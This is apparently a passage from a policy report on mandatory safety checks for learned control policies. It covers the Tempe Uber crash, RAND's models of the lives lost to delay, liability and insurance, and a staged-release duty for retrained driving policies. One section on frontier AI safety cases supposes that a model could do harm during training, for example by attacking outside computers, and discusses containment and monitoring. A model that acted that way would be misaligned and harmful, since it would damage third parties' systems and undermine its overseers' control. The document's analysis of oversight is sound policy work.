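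Limits on exposure let a developer begin before the evidence is complete while restricting how many people a bad policy could hurt. Pennsylvania's 2018 guidance calls for a second operator, or an operator with enhanced training, in test cars that go faster than 25 miles per hour. California issues separate permits for testing with an operator, testing without one, and public service. Arizona's 2015 rules allowed testing with nobody in the car, as long as someone could direct it if necessary.

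### Why require anything?

A passenger in a driverless taxi accepts some risk in return for a journey, while a cyclist in the next lane is exposed to risk without that benefit. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) suggests asking whether the people exposed to a risk benefit from it, have a say in it and know about it. The cyclist probably does none of these. An unconscious patient with sepsis may benefit from a dosing policy but cannot choose or assess it. This argument for mandatory due diligence is weaker for a test pilot on the X-62A, who knows the danger and has volunteered.

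Buyers also struggle to judge the evidence. Suppose two developers each offer a hospital a policy with 3,000 failure-free test episodes. One tested a single version, while the other tested twenty and reported only the last. The hospital sees the same record from both, so the developer that tested a single version can't charge more for its better evidence and may stop paying to produce it.

Suppose another year of testing would cost a developer $50 million in lost sales and prevent ten deaths. If the developer expects to pay $3 million in damages for each death, testing saves it only $30 million, so it makes more money by releasing the policy now. Competition can strengthen this incentive, because a developer may fear that a rival will release first. A rule that binds every developer also removes that fear. Direct evidence that competition causes accidents is hard to find, because companies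 seldom record such a motive.

Developers also assess their own work, choosing the test scenarios, the pass mark and which results to publish. An NTSB investigator said that some developers' voluntary self-assessments "read like marketing brochures", according to The Truth About Cars' *Regulators, Mount Up* (2019).

### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The case concerns automated driving, not reinforcement learning as such. The NTSB traced the crash to an inattentive operator, engineers' software choices, and poor management.

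The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. The engineers also had not designed the software to account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. To avoid braking hard for false alarms, the engineers had programmed it to wait a second, during which the operator was supposed to take over. She had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a video. The car hit the woman at about 39 miles per hour.

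An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, and the NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor safety management and Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to prevent possible radar interference. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had no safety division and rarely reviewed the recordings from the cameras facing the operators.

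A pass mark for finished cars would not have prevented the crash, since this was a test car under human supervision. More mileage would not have helped much either. Uber's cars had already driven the route about 50,000 times, and by the rule of three, even that many trips without a death would rule out only a rate above about one death in 17,000 trips.

An outside reviewer could have found the main weakness without driving the car, by asking what it would do if someone crossed in the middle of a block. Uber's operators had met such pedestrians, and their training covered these encounters. A reviewer could also have questioned having only one operator. Uber obtained a permit from Pennsylvania before it resumed testing there in December 2018, with two operators and a top speed of 25 miles per hour. At that speed, a car has about a third of the kinetic energy it has at 44 miles per hour, the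 speed of the Tempe car a few seconds before impact.

So there are good reasons to think a permit would have helped in Tempe, but they don't prove it. The NTSB acknowledged that no comprehensive study had measured how well state rules work.

NHTSA's refusal of the two main recommendations was lawful. The Eno Center for Transportation explains that the transport department must reply to the NTSB in writing but need not do what it asks. Federal agencies must also weigh the costs and benefits of a safety regulation, but the NTSB can recommend one without doing so. In its *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM*, the board again asked that safety information be mandatory and evaluated. Its later summary, *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, gives closing dates for the recommendations to Uber and to the association of state vehicle administrators, but not for the two to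 NHTSA.

### Could delay cost more lives than it saves?

Human drivers kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, so keeping a safer policy off the road also costs lives. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND estimated how many in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). In simplified form, they calculated

$$L = \sum_t M_t\, s_t\,(h_t - a_t)$$

Here L is the number of lives saved, M_t is the total distance driven in year t, and s_t is the share driven by automated cars. The death rates per mile are h_t for human drivers and a_t for automated cars.

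Suppose Americans drive 3 trillion miles a year and human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, or 30,000 a year. Automated cars that were 10 per cent safer and drove a tenth of the miles would save 300 lives a year. If they were 90 per cent safer and drove 80 per cent of the miles, they would save 21,600. Most of the benefit therefore comes decades after the first release, once the cars are much safer and widely used.

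RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of the team's scenarios:

| | Release when 10% safer than human drivers | Wait until nearly perfect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Cars are nearly perfect | 2035 | 2040 |
| Cars drive 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Kalra and Groves examined 500 scenarios. Early release saved more lives over the long term in all of them, and over the short term in most.

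These results depend on assumptions about how fast people buy the cars and how fast the cars improve. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, explain that users have to supply both because the model predicts neither. In the table, the early cars become nearly perfect five years sooner because more driving is assumed to speed up improvement. That assumption is plausible, but a frozen policy does not learn from the miles it drives. Developers have to retrain it, and Guan and Li's experiment showed that retraining can make a policy much worse. The Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road safety offices, called the analysis "deeply speculative", according to Mozes (2017).

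Nobody could check before release that a car was 10 per cent safer than a human driver, because demonstrating such a reduction in deaths would take about 50 billion miles of driving by Kalra and Paddock's method. RAND's researchers recognise that there is no accepted way to tell whether a car is safer than a human driver. A rule that allowed release at 10 per cent safer would in practice let through some cars that were more dangerous.

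Total deaths can also fall while deaths in one group rise. Suppose human drivers kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians in a city each year, and automated cars would kill 60 occupants and 30 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall by 10 per cent, but pedestrian deaths would rise by half. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) treats the harm done by delay as perhaps the strongest argument against research into how automated cars should behave ethically, but cites the philosopher Patrick Lin's reply that reducing total deaths may still be unethical if one group gains at another's expense.

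Public reaction matters as well. Kalra expected that a backlash against one crash could halt the industry and cost more lives than a cautious start. She thought the right threshold probably lay between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. (During the research, her husband was president of Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles. RAND disclosed this and says he had no influence on the report.)

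The comparison also sets early release against a 20-year wait, but few of the duties described above would take that long. Even a short delay can lead to many deaths if it holds back the whole industry. If every year's benefits arrived one year late, the additional deaths by a fixed date would equal the number of lives that would have been saved in the final year without the delay, or 21,600 in the earlier example. But a six-week review of one retrained policy would delay only that update, and vehicles could usually keep using the old version in the meantime.

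Evidence gathered since 2017 has strengthened the case against delay for at least one developer. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* described the safety benefits as speculative, but Waymo now reports far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Delaying its service would probably lead to more injuries. Waymo's record does not justify rushing another company's untested policy, or a policy for an airliner, where the existing risk is so low that an early release could save very few lives.

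### How a mandate could go wrong

Developers could find it impossible to prove before release that a policy meets a numerical limit on deaths, since the necessary test may take centuries. Regulators who required such proof would either block every policy or accept a calculation that relies on many doubtful assumptions. This is a strong objection to requiring a set level of evidence for rare failures. It doesn't apply to disclosure or to limits on exposure, and developers can meet numerical limits for more frequent outcomes such as minor collisions.

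Developers may also satisfy a checklist without making their system safe. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) point out that an automated car could meet every federal standard and still "drive headfirst into the nearest wall". More standards could help, but a poorly chosen measure can reward the wrong behaviour. Critics of California's compulsory disengagement reports say that a developer could improve its figures by leaving the software in control for longer in dangerous situations.

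If every new version has to go through the whole approval process again, a developer may leave a known fault in place. This objection to mandatory due diligence is particularly serious for reinforcement learning, because repairing a policy often means retraining it. It is a reason to accept old evidence where it still applies, as the FDA tries to do with its change control plans.

Fixed costs fall hardest on small firms. A $10 million review adds $100 per car for a company with 100,000 cars and $100,000 per car for one with 100. However, California's light permit system did not keep developers out. By January 2019, the state had approved 62 companies to test with an operator, though only one, Waymo, had permission to test without one. The permit requirement did not stop Waymo from later building the largest driverless service in the country, though nobody can tell whether the company would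 have grown faster without it.

### Liability, insurance and voluntary standards

Liability makes a developer pay for harm after it happens, without a regulator having to choose a test. In the earlier example, damages of $10 million per death would make the extra year of testing worthwhile. But this works only if injured people can prove what went wrong and the developer can afford to pay. Two deaths would use up all the assets of a company worth $20 million, so the threat of damages gives it no added financial reason to prevent further deaths.

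After a woman died in the Tempe crash, Uber settled with members of her family within two weeks, on undisclosed terms. It also set up an independent safety department, restored the second operator and kept the Volvo's emergency braking switched on. These changes came too late to save her. Liability may have encouraged them, but so may the bad publicity, the federal investigation and the governor's suspension of Uber's testing.

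Insurers could act earlier, by charging more to cover a risky learned policy or refusing to cover it. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars drives 50 million miles a year. At the human rates that Kalra and Paddock used, it would cause about 38 reported injuries and half a death. An insurer could notice a doubling of injuries within a year, but could learn almost nothing about deaths. If the developer released a new version every month, the insurer would have only about three injuries by which to judge each one. Arizona's 2018 order made insurance one of its few conditions for testing without anyone in the car, but an insurer may agree on a price without examining how the developer tested the software. There is little evidence so far on whether insurance makes developers of learned policies more careful.

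Voluntary standards have a mixed record. The engineering body SAE published guidelines on training and supervising test operators in March 2015, three years before Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, but no law required Uber to follow them. By November 2019, only 16 developers had sent NHTSA a self-assessment, although California alone had issued 62 testing permits. The NTSB has since said that many of the reports lack meaningful safety or technical information.

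Pennsylvania did better with a voluntary permit. All six companies testing there applied for one, and state officials sent every application back for more information or clarification before approving it. The officials thought companies wanted the permit because it was a stamp of approval. Six companies are too few to show that this would work elsewhere, but the comparison with NHTSA suggests that voluntary schemes work better when someone reads the evidence and can withhold approval.

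### Safety cases for frontier models

A similar debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, whose developers also use reinforcement learning. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of this training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run while it gathered more evidence about the model's behaviour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The following month, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, set out the company's support for mandatory national safety rules based on what a model can do. OpenAI then argued, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that safety cases should be required before frontier reinforcement-learning runs continue. This check would come earlier than the approval of a finished controller. A flight policy in a simulator can't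 crash a real aircraft, so regulators can wait until training ends and examine one frozen network with a defined task. A frontier model could do harm during training, for example by attacking outside computers, and its abilities change as it trains. Its safety case therefore has to cover containment and monitoring during the run, and may need updating before the run ends. Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, consider such cases useful for companies and governments, but say they need more work before they can substantially inform decisions.

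### A possible duty for a retrained policy

Suppose a company runs 1,000 driverless taxis that each cover 200 miles a day, and its developers have retrained the driving policy to fix a fault. The law could require four steps:

1. The developers register the new version with an independent assessor before its final test. They explain what they changed and which older evidence they still rely on.
2. The assessor tests the version once, in scenarios that the developers haven't seen. The pass mark becomes stricter with each registered attempt.
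3. The company puts the version in no more than 50 cars for the first month, in half the fleet for the second and in every car from the third. It goes back to the old version if collisions or hard braking exceed limits agreed in advance.
4. The assessor publishes the number of attempts, the results and the later crash record.

Mandatory due diligence does not require anyone to prove a death rate in advance, which would be impossible. Developers no longer grade their own final test, and buyers can see whether a version passed on its first attempt or its twentieth. Every company faces the same delay, so each has less incentive to release early.

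The duty would still slow down repairs. Suppose the old fault causes three serious crashes a month across the fleet. Suppose also that a bad regression would cause 30 a month in total if the new version were in every car, and that the company would need a month to notice. These are the expected crashes:

| | Release to every car at once | Staged release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The repair works (first three months) | 0 | 4.4 |
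| The repair causes a bad regression (first month) | 30 | 4.4 |

Staging prevents more crashes than it allows if the chance of such a regression is above about one in seven. Ordinary retraining may carry a risk that high. The chance could be much lower for a repair like Guan and Li's, which leaves the original policy in control most of the time, and the law would need to provide a faster route for such repairs. Developers would have a reason to claim that every repair qualified, so the assessor would have to decide which ones did. In many cases the company could avoid the choice between staging and the faster route by keeping its cars away from the situations that trigger the fault until the repair was ready.

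The limit of 50 cars would not necessarily hurt small firms, since a company with 20 could use its whole fleet from the first day. But that company would need 75 days to drive the 300,000 miles that 50 cars cover in a month, and it would pay the same assessor's fee from much smaller revenues.

NHTSA's objection also remains. The assessor needs a sound way to judge a driving policy, and developers may disagree about which scenarios matter. If the assessor's simulator has the same errors as the developers', a dangerous version can pass. The duty also doesn't give cyclists near the first 50 cars any choice about the risk, although it gives them more information and limits how many are exposed.

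A hospital would learn less from the first stage, because a few hundred patients are too few to reveal a rare dosing error. Starting small would protect the other patients for a while, but the hospital would probably extend the policy to them before discovering the error.
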